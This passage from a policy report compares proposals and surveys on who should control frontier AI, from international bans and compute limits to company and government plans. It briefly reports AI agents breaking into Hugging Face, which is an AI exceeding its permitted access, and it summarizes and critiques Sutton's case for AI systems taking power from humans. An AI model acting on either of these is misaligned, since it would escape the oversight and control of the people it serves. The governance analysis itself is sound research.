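Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, defended a conditional ban against Ball in a debate that Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Metaverse Imagen's *Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?* summarizes his proposal that companies show a system could not, for example, overthrow the government or escape human control, so the law wouldn't need to define superintelligence. A regulator would still have to decide whether the evidence was good enough. The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, wants governments to do this. In a *Statement* of September 24, 2026, he called on every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, and to halt recursive self-improvement,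 in which AI develops better AI.

Scher and colleagues would rely on measurable limits. Their draft agreement sorts training runs by the number of operations:

- Below 10^22, developers need no permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, they need approval and monitoring.
- Above 10^24, training is illegal.

Under the rules Scher and colleagues propose, the community-trained Covenant-72B, which used about 5 × 10^23 operations, would have needed approval. DeepSeek's V3, which used about seven times as many, would have been illegal. Scher and colleagues would also forbid anyone to keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Those chips together cost about $500,000 in 2025. MacAskill's consortium would set its training limit at 10^27 operations, a thousand times higher than theirs.

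Limits on computing power wouldn't be enough, because better algorithms let developers achieve the same result with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls threefold each year. At that rate, in about two years a model that needs 10^25 operations today would need only 10^24, the most the agreement allows. They would therefore restrict research too, and check on researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They dislike this part of their plan but consider it necessary.

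Such an enforcer could become oppressive. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, one to ten people might control a superintelligence, which would be far worse. The comparison is fair if the enforcers obey their own ban. In the draft, the United States and China would be the first members of the council in charge, and they are also best placed to cheat. They would check on each other, which should work as long as they remain distrustful. But if they agreed to exempt their armies, the other countries could do little to stop them.

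Most supporters of a ban accept states as enforcers. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* explains that leaving force to the state is attractive because people can learn the law and avoid breaking it, even if it is unjust, whereas they can't predict violence that might come from anyone.

Miotti and Browne would each start with a ban in one country, then build a coalition. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, Chinese companies would catch up in about six months. A country might still show other governments that it was serious by adopting a national ban, but it would need to persuade them quickly. The draft agreement begins with export controls and sanctions against countries that refuse to join, and leaves open stronger measures to disrupt their projects.

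### A halt and a national project compared

Barnett and Scher describe four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. They favor one of these, a halt, and compare it with a US national project in which the government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development everywhere.

| Function | Halt | US national project |
|---|---|---|
| Owning | Left open | The government, or companies in partnership with it |
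| Developing | Nobody at the frontier, then perhaps one international project | The government, alone or with companies |
| Deciding release and use | States, which allow only systems that pose little risk | The government |
| Making rules | States, by agreement | The government, perhaps for the whole world |
| Inspecting and stopping | An authority still to be chosen | The government, at home and abroad |
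| Distributing the gains | States, as more equal participants | The government, which might share gains to placate other countries |

A halt and a national project both need the power to stop AI projects around the world, although only the national project would develop frontier AI. States would create that power by agreement in a halt, whereas the United States would gain it by winning the race. Some of the preparations are the same, such as controlling chip exports and protecting model weights from theft. A national project could turn into a halt if its leaders decided the work was too dangerous.

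Barnett and Scher suggest that the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of countries could operate the Off Switch, and they list who should do so among their open research questions. The Security Council would be a difficult choice because any of its five permanent members could veto a halt.

In the "light-touch" scenario, which resembles the present, companies develop AI with little government involvement. In the "threat of sabotage" scenario, rival countries keep AI below a dangerous level by threatening to attack each other's projects. This would be a ban without a treaty or common enforcer, and it would work only if each country could see what the others were doing and act in time.

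They also rate the risks of each scenario:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Permanent dictatorship or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are their own judgments, but they help to test the claim that it doesn't matter who holds frontier AI. They rate the risk of losing control as high whether companies or the US government are in charge, as Miotti's argument implies, but the choice between the two does affect the other three risks. The ratings also suggest that a halt would carry at least as much risk of permanent dictatorship as the present situation. Barnett and Scher warn that central control of computing power during a long halt would create a major risk of authoritarian rule.

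### Letting AI systems decide

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, takes nearly the opposite view, that people should welcome AI systems that take over from them. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he reasons that the world has no consensus on how to act, that people will eventually create true intelligence, that it will surpass them, and that power flows to the most intelligent agents.

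In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, Sutton recommends "decentralized cooperation" over "centralized control based on fear/safety". According to The Logic's *Sutton warns of risk of ‘centralized control of AI’*, his examples of centralized control include calls to pause AI development and restrict computing power, which he compared to speech restrictions and tariffs. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that he has also said it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves.

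Sutton's four steps are a prediction, and they don't show that the outcome would be good. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out to him in 2025 that people would worry about handing power to future humans if those humans were going to be Nazis. Sutton answered that most people have little influence over governments or nuclear weapons anyway, and that humanity's record is poor. He also said that change should be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with a transfer of power that most people never agreed to. Anyone who takes consent seriously has a reason to support the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for public support before superintelligence is developed.

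### Is "no one" a sixth answer?

Classifying "no one" as a sixth answer would hide important disagreements among its supporters. The other answers name a kind of body, whereas this one is defined by what people should not build. Sanders would assign enforcement to the US government, and Scher and colleagues to an international institution. The Statement on Superintelligence does not indicate which enforcer its signatories want, and they include both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser.

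It is better to treat "no one" as a separate answer about development, and to record which systems the ban covers, how long it lasts and who enforces it. Its supporters can then be classified by whom they trust with the AI they would allow. Survey respondents who answer "none of the above" don't necessarily belong in this group, because they may distrust every institution without wanting a ban. Sutton's view fits better as a sixth answer because it names a holder of control, but few people share it.

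## What surveys show about whom people trust

Few people have a worked-out view of who should control frontier AI, so researchers ask them to choose from a list of answers. Most lists include governments and companies, and some include international bodies. Open communities are represented only by an option for no oversight, if at all. The lists vary a lot and the questions concern different functions of control, so the surveys are hard to compare.

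### RAND's survey of Americans

In March and April 2025, Sargent and colleagues surveyed 2,000 US adults about the six organizational forms in their taxonomy. The respondents belonged to the American Life Panel, a group that RAND surveys regularly and weights to match the adult population. The researchers described increasingly capable AI systems and asked, "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" Respondents could choose one form or "none of the above", and saw the options in random order.

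"None of the above" was the most popular answer. Among people who chose one of the forms, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a public-private partnership. Private firms and the US government had moderate support.

Respondents who chose "none of the above" may have had no opinion, which is how Sargent and colleagues interpret the answer, or they may have trusted no institution with these systems. The question was about trust and the list had no "don't know" option, so either group could have chosen it. The survey can't separate the two, though a good proposal might win over the undecided and fail with the distrustful. Few respondents were indifferent to oversight itself. Asked how important it was to monitor and oversee the most capable systems, 48% gave it 10 out of 10 and 78% gave it at least 6.

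A regression then tested which attitudes were associated with which answer. The table shows how the odds of choosing each option over "none of the above" changed when a respondent's rating was one point higher, holding the other factors constant. "Unclear" marks results that chance could easily explain.

| Option | Monitoring rated one point more important | Concern about Chinese leadership one point higher |
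|---|---|---|
| Multinational partnership | +23% | −4% (unclear) |
| US government | +12% | +14% |
| Public-private partnership | +2% (unclear) | +4% (unclear) |
| Private firms | −9% | +11% |
| No oversight necessary | −27% | 0% (unclear) |
| Foreign government | −31% | +12% (unclear) |

These percentages come from the regression's coefficients, which are logarithms. The coefficient for monitoring and multinational partnerships is 0.208, so each additional point in the rating multiplies the odds by e^0.208, or about 1.23. A person who rated monitoring at 10 therefore had about 2.8 times the odds of someone who rated it at 5.

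People who worried about China leaned toward American institutions, whether public or private, but the sample as a whole was not nationalist. Respondents still favored partnerships overall, even though 72% rated their concern about Chinese leadership at 6 or higher and the same share rated the importance of American leadership that high.

People who cared about American leadership were more likely to choose each form, including a foreign government, so this concern mostly distinguishes people who chose any form from those who chose none. Men and people in households earning over $50,000 were more likely to choose either kind of partnership, and men were also more likely to choose private firms. The regression did not include political party, a serious omission for a survey taken about two months into President Trump's second term, because concern about China may partly reflect party loyalty.

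### An experiment in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between two invented proposals with randomly varied features instead of naming a favorite institution. If proposals with a certain feature win more often, the feature must be making them more attractive, because random variation leaves no other systematic difference between proposals with and without it.

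Each proposal for regulating AI had three features:

- It aimed to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it.
- It would apply at either the national or the international level.

In December 2025, 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States took part through online panels. Each compared nine pairs of proposals, three about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare.

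A proposal's aim mattered most. Proposals for safety won 12.5 percentage points more often than proposals for innovation. Proposals from governments won only 2.9 points more often than those from firms, and international proposals beat national ones by the same margin. These averages somewhat understate people's preferences, because the two proposals matched on any given feature in about 43% of pairs. When one proposal was for safety and the other for innovation, the safety proposal won about 61% of the time. When one came from a government and the other from firms, the government's won about 52.5% of the time, so people preferred public to private regulation but were close to evenly divided.

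The averages also hide large differences between countries.

| Country | Government over firms, in points | International over national, in points |
|---|---|---|
| China | +10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | +5.7 | +4.2 |
| United Kingdom | +5.2 | +3.4 |
| United States | +2.8 | +0.4 (unclear) |
| India | +1.6 (unclear) | +5.4 |
| Brazil | −2.6 | +4.6 |
| South Africa | −3.0 (unclear) | +7.0 |
| All seven | +2.9 | +2.9 |

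Chinese respondents strongly preferred government authority and wanted it at the national level. Americans slightly preferred government and were indifferent about the level. Brazilians leaned toward firms and international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two leading AI powers have less reason to accept international limits, and that people turn to companies where the state is less able to govern complex technology. Both explanations are reasonable, but seven countries are too few to test them. Some Chinese respondents may also have hesitated to choose against their government, although choosing between packages reveals less about a person's views than answering a direct question.

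Preferences also varied by subject. People had no clear preference between governments and firms on workplace AI, but they preferred governments by 4.6 points on policing and 3.4 points on warfare. Support for international rules was strongest on warfare, at 5 points. None of the questions was specifically about frontier models. All were about who should write rules, so someone could choose the government's proposal every time and still want companies to own and develop AI.

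The preference for government was also fragile. Respondents saw the three subjects in random order, and the preference was stronger in later sets of questions, by 4 points in the second and 2.9 points in the third compared with the first. Since it averaged 2.9 points across all three sets, it must have been less than one point in the first. People may have formed a view as they went along, or their answers may have become more automatic. About 39% of respondents failed an attention check that told them to ignore a question about their news sources and tick only radio and TikTok. Excluding them made the preferences slightly stronger, so inattention probably doesn't explain the results.

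Social position mattered more than ideology. Highly educated people with high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favored government over firms by 8.6 points more than people with none of these advantages. Officials and researchers who assume the public shares their preference for government may therefore be overestimating public support for it.

### American polls of 2025 and 2026

American pollsters have mostly asked about regulation. In December 2025, Fox News (2025) asked 1,001 registered voters whom they trusted "most to regulate the development and use of artificial intelligence" in the United States. The tech industry came first with 28%, followed by state governments with 26%, Congress with 24% and the president with 11%. Another 11% said nobody should regulate AI.

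More voters chose the tech industry than any other single option, but 61% chose some part of government. Fewer might have chosen "the government" if the list had offered it, because a voter who trusts the state of Texas may prefer Google to Congress. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that women and younger voters leaned toward the industry, while men and voters over 65 leaned toward Congress.

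Fox News, by contrast, let voters assign responsibility to more than one body in its May 2026 poll. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports that 54% wanted the tech industry to have a great deal of responsibility, 51% the federal government and 39% the states. Because the first two figures total 105%, at least 5% of voters wanted both the industry and the federal government to have a great deal, and probably far more did. The poll also found that 51% wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49% wanted it to act independently. About six in ten Democrats favored coordination, and about six in ten Republicans opposed it.

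The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults in the fall of 2025. The polling firm, Bryson Gillette, asked who should determine "whether and how to develop advanced AI" (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). International scientific organizations came first, followed by national regulatory agencies, independent scientific organizations and the companies developing AI. The Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes the agencies as a very close second and says that about half of adults favored one of the two kinds of scientific organization.

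Before answering, respondents read descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. The second warned that AI might go from expert-level to superhuman within weeks, which could well have increased support for outside control. The survey is still useful because it offered scientists as an option. It also tested what respondents knew about AI's present abilities. Those who knew most put the two kinds of scientific organization first and second for both types of AI, while those who knew least put the companies first. But people who were familiar with AI in other ways, because they called themselves experts, used it often or worked in technology, were more open to company involvement.

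In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked whether the federal government or state governments "should take the lead on regulating artificial intelligence". Those were the only two options, and 52% chose the federal government.

### Confidence and the party in power

People can pick the body they trust most from a list and still not trust it much. The Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports how many Americans had little or no confidence in the government "to regulate use of AI effectively" and in US companies "to develop and use AI responsibly".

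| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government, to regulate | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| The government, to regulate | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| Companies, to develop and use AI | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| Companies, to develop and use AI | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Majorities doubted both, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that people who chose "none of the above" in RAND's survey were more distrustful than undecided. Fox News left that option out of its December question, so voters who distrusted everyone had to choose the body they distrusted least, say that AI shouldn't be regulated, or refuse to answer.

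Republicans and Democrats switched positions on trusting the government when the presidency changed parties. Republicans were 16 points more skeptical of the government under President Biden, and Democrats were 13 points more skeptical under President Trump. In June 2025, 52% of Republicans but only 30% of Democrats thought the government could properly regulate AI, according to Fox News' *Lawmakers debate AI regulation in Trump's spending bill* (2025). Many Americans who say they trust or distrust "the government" with AI are evidently thinking of the current administration. Theorists who want national governments to control frontier AI usually mean institutions that will outlast any president, so polls are a poor guide to support for their view.

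In 2019, 58% of voters saw big government as a greater threat to the country's future than big tech, and 35% said the opposite. By June 2026, 52% named big tech and 47% big government, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*. Yet a month earlier, more voters had wanted to give a great deal of responsibility for AI to the tech industry than to the federal government. The two results are compatible if voters took "responsibility" to mean an obligation to fix problems, which people can assign to companies they don't trust.

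Earlier surveys found similar doubts about institutions, but the US military was an exception. In 2018, about half of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in it to develop AI, roughly as many as trusted university researchers. Machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2019, by contrast, had little trust in national militaries to shape AI in the public interest. They also had little trust in Facebook and Chinese tech companies, and moderate trust in most Western tech companies. They trusted international and scientific organizations most, as Americans did in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey. Few recent polls offer the military as a separate answer, although the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has made it an obvious one to include.

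### How the wording changes the answer

The verb in a survey question usually shows which kind of control the question is about. "Operate" suggests release and use, "regulate" suggests making rules, and "determine whether and how to develop" suggests development and perhaps the power to stop it. Someone could name a different body for each without being inconsistent.

Several polls measure support for a single proposal, without giving respondents a competing body to choose. In a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, a Washington advocacy group, 68% of likely voters supported a government review of the most advanced models before wide release, the Miami Herald reports. In September, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

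| What the body would do | Options | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manage and operate | Six forms, or none | None first, then the two partnerships | Sargent and colleagues |
| Determine whether and how to develop | Scientific bodies, agencies, companies and others | International scientific organizations first, companies fourth | Bryson Gillette |
| Regulate | Industry, states, Congress, president, or no regulation | Industry first, with 28% | Fox News |
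| Take the lead on regulating | Federal or state governments | Federal, with 52% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Have a great deal of responsibility | Each body rated separately | Industry 54%, federal government 51% | Balara |
| Review models before release | Government, for or against | 68% in favor | Miami Herald |

Companies trailed the partnerships on operating AI but came first on regulating it. If the verb were decisive, the results would be nearly the reverse, with companies doing best on operating AI, which is their job, and governments doing best on regulating it. The answer options explain the results better than the verbs do, because Fox News split the government into three parts and offered no partnership, scientific body or "none of the above". But the verb and the options changed together from poll to poll, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. A survey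 could measure this by giving everyone the same options and assigning the verb at random.

Survey reports often replace the verb used in the question. Sargent and colleagues asked about managing and operating AI, but present the answers under the heading "Who should oversee advanced AI?" Balara describes the Fox News question about regulating AI as one about who should "oversee" it. The distinction between operating AI and regulating it matters because some proposals, such as Amodei's, deliberately give the two jobs to different bodies.

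A question's wording can also favor one side. TechNet (2025), an industry lobby, found that 68% of voters agreed that states and localities might lack the expertise to spot security flaws and shouldn't set standards for AI security. The question combined two opinions and included a reason for only one answer. A Fox News poll the following month included no such reason, and voters trusted states slightly more than Congress.

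Naming a politician may also raise support. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), from another advocacy group, Republican voters were told in May that President Trump was considering a plan for the government to test advanced AI before release, and 77% supported it. In June, the AI Policy Institute asked about a review by "the government", and 64% of Republicans supported it. The polls differed in other ways, but Pew's figures would lead one to expect this gap.

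People's approval of a single proposal is weak evidence of whom they would most like to control frontier AI. Someone who would prefer an international agency can still support an American review if the only alternative in the question is no review. People can also want a government to do a job that they think it is doing badly. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that in October 2026 about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

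### Do the five answers form one scale?

If the five answers lay along a single line, a survey could give each person one number, as polls do with left and right in politics. The most obvious lines run from public to private control, from national to international, and from concentrated to dispersed.

| Answer | Public or private | National or international | Concentrated or dispersed |
|---|---|---|---|
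| National governments | Public | National | Either: one project, or many licensed developers |
| Private firms | Private | Either: one home country, but customers and shareholders anywhere | Either: one company or several |
| International institutions | Public | International | Either: a joint developer, or an inspector of many |
| Multistakeholder bodies | Mixed | Either: Hassabis's is American, Landemore's is global | Either: one standards body, or Ball's competing certifiers |
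| Open communities | Unclear: not the state, but no owner who can exclude others | Neither: copies cross borders | Dispersed |

National governments and international institutions fall at the same point on the line from public to private, although the White House accepts one and rejects the other. The second line separates those two, but the rest have no fixed position on it. Only open communities have a definite place on the third line. A single licensed company and a nationalized project are close together on it, even though Thierer and Ackerman would regard them as opposites.

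Some other ordering might still work, but one test applies to every ordering. If the answers fall on a line, people should prefer answers close to their favorite over answers farther away in the same direction. So of any three answers, nobody should rank the middle one last, because whichever side their favorite is on, one of the other two is farther away.

No single line can represent everyone's preferences among the five answers, because national governments, private firms and international institutions are each somebody's last choice of the three. The Trump administration would put international institutions last. Ackerman, who wants to nationalize the companies, would probably put private firms last. Someone who shares Buterin's fear of armies could put national governments last and still accept an international body that no single army controls. Any line containing all five answers would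 put one of these three between the other two, and people whose preferences fit the line would never rank the middle one last. A line might still fit most people, but a survey would need to ask for full rankings to find out, and these surveys recorded mainly first choices.

The RAND regression is a partial substitute. If the answers formed one scale, every attitude that moved people along it should put the answers in the same order or the reverse order. People who valued monitoring moved most toward multinational partnerships, then toward the US government, then toward public-private partnerships, and away from private firms. This order isn't a scale from public to private, because a foreign government, which is just as public as the American one, is at the bottom. Concern about China produces another order, with the US government and private firms close together at one end and multinational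 partnerships at the other. The US government is next to multinational partnerships in the first order and farthest from them in the second. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance, but the pattern suggests at least two scales.

Lundgren and Tallberg's results also suggest that people judge who makes the rules separately from how far the rules reach. Germans preferred government and international rules, Chinese respondents preferred government and national rules, and Brazilians preferred private and international rules, so a country's preference on one question did not reveal its preference on the other. Across the whole sample, making a proposal international changed its appeal by almost the same amount whether governments or firms had written it.

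Surveys provide hardly any evidence about whether people want control of AI to be concentrated. The conjoint experiment did not test this, and the only answer the RAND and Fox News surveys offered supporters of open communities was that AI needs no oversight or regulation, a view that Buterin, for one, does not hold. A conjoint experiment could fill the gap by also varying whether one developer, several developers or anyone would have the most capable models. It would also show whether people who distrust both Washington and the tech companies want control spread more widely or want someone else to have it.

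## Classifying actors with mixed or conditional answers

Since 2023, OpenAI has called for an international inspectorate, a federal law and an agreement among AI companies. Putting the company under only one of the five answers means ignoring some of these proposals or concluding that it keeps changing its mind. Many other actors are just as hard to classify, for different reasons.

### Four reasons why one label fails

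Some actors want different holders for different functions. The Trump administration is content to leave OpenAI in private hands, but in the summer of 2026 the company agreed to offer its GPT-5.6 models first to government-approved partners, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). OpenAI's shareholders still owned the models, while officials helped decide who could use them.

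Other actors' answers change once AI passes some threshold of capability or danger, so a single label describes them correctly only below that threshold. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) would let companies and open-source projects work without licenses or audits below a high capability threshold, and would put any effort above it under an international authority. Vitalik Buterin favors decentralized AI but would accept a global stop button if the danger became extreme.

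An actor's ideal can also differ from the best option that seems feasible. William MacAskill proposes a consortium in which the United States holds a majority of shares, because he assumes it would refuse to join for less. Recording this plan as his ideal would overstate his support for American power.

Finally, people adjust what they say to their audience. In July 2026 Axios reported that the administration was promoting deregulation in public while officials admitted in private that a completely hands-off approach was untenable. Officials had already improvised restrictions twice that summer because they feared cyberattacks, first on Anthropic's models and then on GPT-5.6.

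The same pair of statements can fit several of these explanations. Suppose a company head tells Congress that a federal agency should test frontier models, and tells the UN that an international body should. Both statements are about testing, so a division of functions can't explain the difference. The speaker might see the agency as a feasible substitute for the international body, might intend the agency for today's models and the international body for stronger ones, or might be telling each audience what it wants to hear. If the speaker mentions no ranking or threshold in either text, a careful coder leaves the reason open.

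### Recording a mixed answer

A classification can handle such cases by recording several facts about each actor instead of one. The procedure below is only an illustration, and other versions could work as well. For each text, a coder records:

1. The date, the speaker and the audience, and whether the speaker represents an organization.
2. The holder that the text names for each of the six functions, with a blank wherever it names none.
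3. Any condition attached to a holder, such as a level of capability, a treaty or a failed test.
4. The holder the speaker would ideally choose and the one the speaker recommends now, if the text distinguishes them.

When an actor doesn't name a holder, coders leave the holder blank rather than guess. For example, they leave it blank for a speech in favor of "democratic control", which could mean control by a parliament, a citizens' assembly or a regulator.

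When two texts conflict on the same function, the coder keeps both. The newer text usually deserves more weight, but so does the more detailed one. For example, a draft law has to specify who can stop a model, which a speech can leave out.

Dates matter because people change jobs and opinions. Demis Hassabis was running Google DeepMind when he published his plan in July 2026, but by August 6 Nolan (2026) had reported that he was stepping down as chief executive. His essay is good evidence of the company's position in July but weaker evidence for December. However, Google's own framework, published in June, also copied the structure of FINRA, the brokerage regulator, according to Lawfare. That makes it more likely that the company's view outlasted his tenure.

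### Measuring agreement between coders

A coder's results are useful only if someone else reading the same texts would usually reach the same ones. Two coders can check this by working separately and comparing their answers. The percentage on which they agree is too flattering, though, because they would sometimes agree even if they assigned labels at random. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

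kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two coders read 50 texts and record who should make the rules. They agree on 38, so the observed agreement is 38 ÷ 50 = 0.76. Each coder chose national governments for 40% of the texts, private firms for 30%, international institutions for 20% and multistakeholder bodies for 10%. If they had handed out labels at random in these proportions, both would have chosen national governments for 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the texts. Adding the other three labels gives the chance agreement:

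0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30

kappa = (0.76 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.30) = 0.46 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.66

The coders achieved about two thirds of the agreement possible beyond chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Values from 0.61 to 0.80 are commonly called "substantial", but these cutoffs are arbitrary. The estimate is also rough because the sample had only 50 texts, and its 95% confidence interval is about 0.49 to 0.83.

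Kappa can be low even when coders agree on most texts. This is likely to happen with development, because most actors want companies to do it. If both coders assigned development to companies in 90% of texts and to governments in 10%, chance agreement would be 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Agreement on 88% of the texts would then give a kappa of only (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33. Coders should calculate kappa separately for each function and report it with the raw agreement. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, but it needs categories that form a scale, and the five answers don't.

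The 12 texts the coders disagreed on may be more useful than the kappa. If most of them were about bodies like the one Hassabis proposes, the coders would need a clearer rule for organizations that industry funds and a government supervises. A high kappa doesn't prove the labels are right, because two coders who misunderstand a text in the same way will agree about it.

### Seven actors

The next two tables show the results of applying the procedure to seven actors. No second coder checked these results. To save space, the first table merges owning with developing and leaves out the distribution of gains.

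| Actor | Owning and developing | Deciding release and use | Making rules | Inspecting and stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Companies | Companies | Governments, with voluntary standards among companies | A federal center tests but can't block |
| Anthropic | Companies | Companies, unless the government blocks a model | Congress | Outside testers inspect; a federal agency can stop |
| Google DeepMind | Companies | Companies, later within a standards body's tests | The standards body, under federal supervision | The standards body, once a law requires its approval |
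| Bostrom | Investors worldwide own; companies develop | Companies, unless the host government objects | The host government | The host government |
| MacAskill | A consortium of countries owns; hired companies develop | The consortium, by a two-thirds vote | The consortium | Its members, by vote and perhaps by kill switch |
| Sanders | The public owns half; companies develop, but nobody may build superintelligence | Companies, unless a public commission or a new agency objects | Congress and the new agency | The new agency |
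| US administration | Companies, perhaps with a federal minority stake | Companies, apart from occasional federal orders and requests | Mostly companies, under a voluntary accord | Company boards audit; the government sometimes stops access |

| Actor | Main condition | Ideal and feasible choices | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Shared limits as AI approaches and passes human ability | A US-led international forum; meanwhile, federal and state laws and agreement among labs | Proposals of June to November 2026 |
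| Anthropic | A speed limit on AI that improves itself | Binding law; voluntary steps until it passes | Amodei's essays of June, September and November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Tests become mandatory after they prove reliable | Not distinguished | Google's framework, June 2026; Hassabis's essay, July 2026 |
| Bostrom | Closer work with the government if AI advances very fast | Offers his model as achievable, not ideal | Paper of 2025 |
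| MacAskill | The case is strongest if AI rapidly improves itself | A UN-led project would be more legitimate; a US-led coalition is more feasible | Forethought's plan, and his later doubts about it |
| Sanders | A pause on advanced AI until the agency has safety rules | Not distinguished | Bills announced in June and September 2026 |
| US administration | Intervenes when it sees a threat to national security | Not distinguished | Orders, accord and speeches of June to September 2026 |

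Anthropic's row would have looked different in June, when Dario Amodei wanted an agency that could block individual models. In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress across the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, partly because AI had been advancing so fast since about the summer. In his November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed principles for legislation. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) counts five, including evaluators inside the companies and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei would still give these powers to the government, but a speed limit would also give it some control over development, a change that a classification would miss if it recorded only who holds the powers.

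The administration is the hardest of the seven to code because some of its policy is secret. In August it was keeping its framework for evaluating new models private, and critics quoted by Nolan warned that Washington might be quietly deciding which companies got a head start. Coders must rely on orders and speeches, and an order is better evidence of what officials did in a crisis than of what they would prefer. The administration also treats models differently depending on their origin. In July it defended open-weight models in general while accusing the Chinese company Moonshot of distillation, or training its model on the outputs of a stronger one, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

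### OpenAI from 2023 to 2026

In OpenAI's 2023 proposal, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever expected that superintelligence would eventually need something like the IAEA, with the power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Companies could start by voluntarily adopting some of the future agency's requirements, and individual countries could then enforce them. They also wanted the leading developers to coordinate. Major governments might set up a joint project that absorbed many existing efforts, or everyone might agree to limit how much frontier capabilities grew each year.

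By 2026 OpenAI was concentrating on federal policy. Its June 2 blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, argues that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules. It proposes that Congress turn the common parts of state laws, such as California's SB 53, into a national framework that would replace state rules on the same risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, would get permanent legal status, more money and access to classified computers. Once CAISI was ready, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release.

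However, CAISI could only recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings, explain its response and decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline for any reason, including a shortage of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty, so a government that underfunded CAISI would weaken even the requirement to wait.

On September 23, Altman made his case to the UN Security Council at a meeting that France had convened. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026). Altman said that companies should not train models without a strong case that people could keep control of them. He wanted common standards for testing models and keeping human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance.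 He said the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone."

Amodei addressed the same meeting, as did the head of Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents had broken into two months earlier. Amodei asked countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to adopt common standards for testing. The two executives' requests were more limited than the headline of AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), which was a plea for the world to control AI. Under common standards, countries would help make rules and inspect models, while companies would still own and develop the models.

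The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to make a single set of global standards central to the G20's work when Britain leads the group in 2027. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the White House, rejected new global controls. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted every country to be free to choose its own AI technology, and recommended open-source models. The executives thus got little encouragement from the United States and China, the two governments with authority over the most frontier developers.

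In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30), Altman and Brockman propose to their competitors that AI labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI's post doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on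 Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) says outsiders can't verify OpenAI's scores because the company calculates them on its internal code. Unless the labs agree on an inspector, each will judge its own compliance.

### Contradictions or different functions?

Two statements contradict each other only if they assign the same function to different holders, over the same systems and at the same time. The table compares OpenAI's proposals on two functions.

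| Date | Proposal | Who makes rules | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Inspectorate for superintelligence | An international authority | The same authority |
| June 2026 | Federal blueprint | Democratic governments, starting with Congress | The developer |
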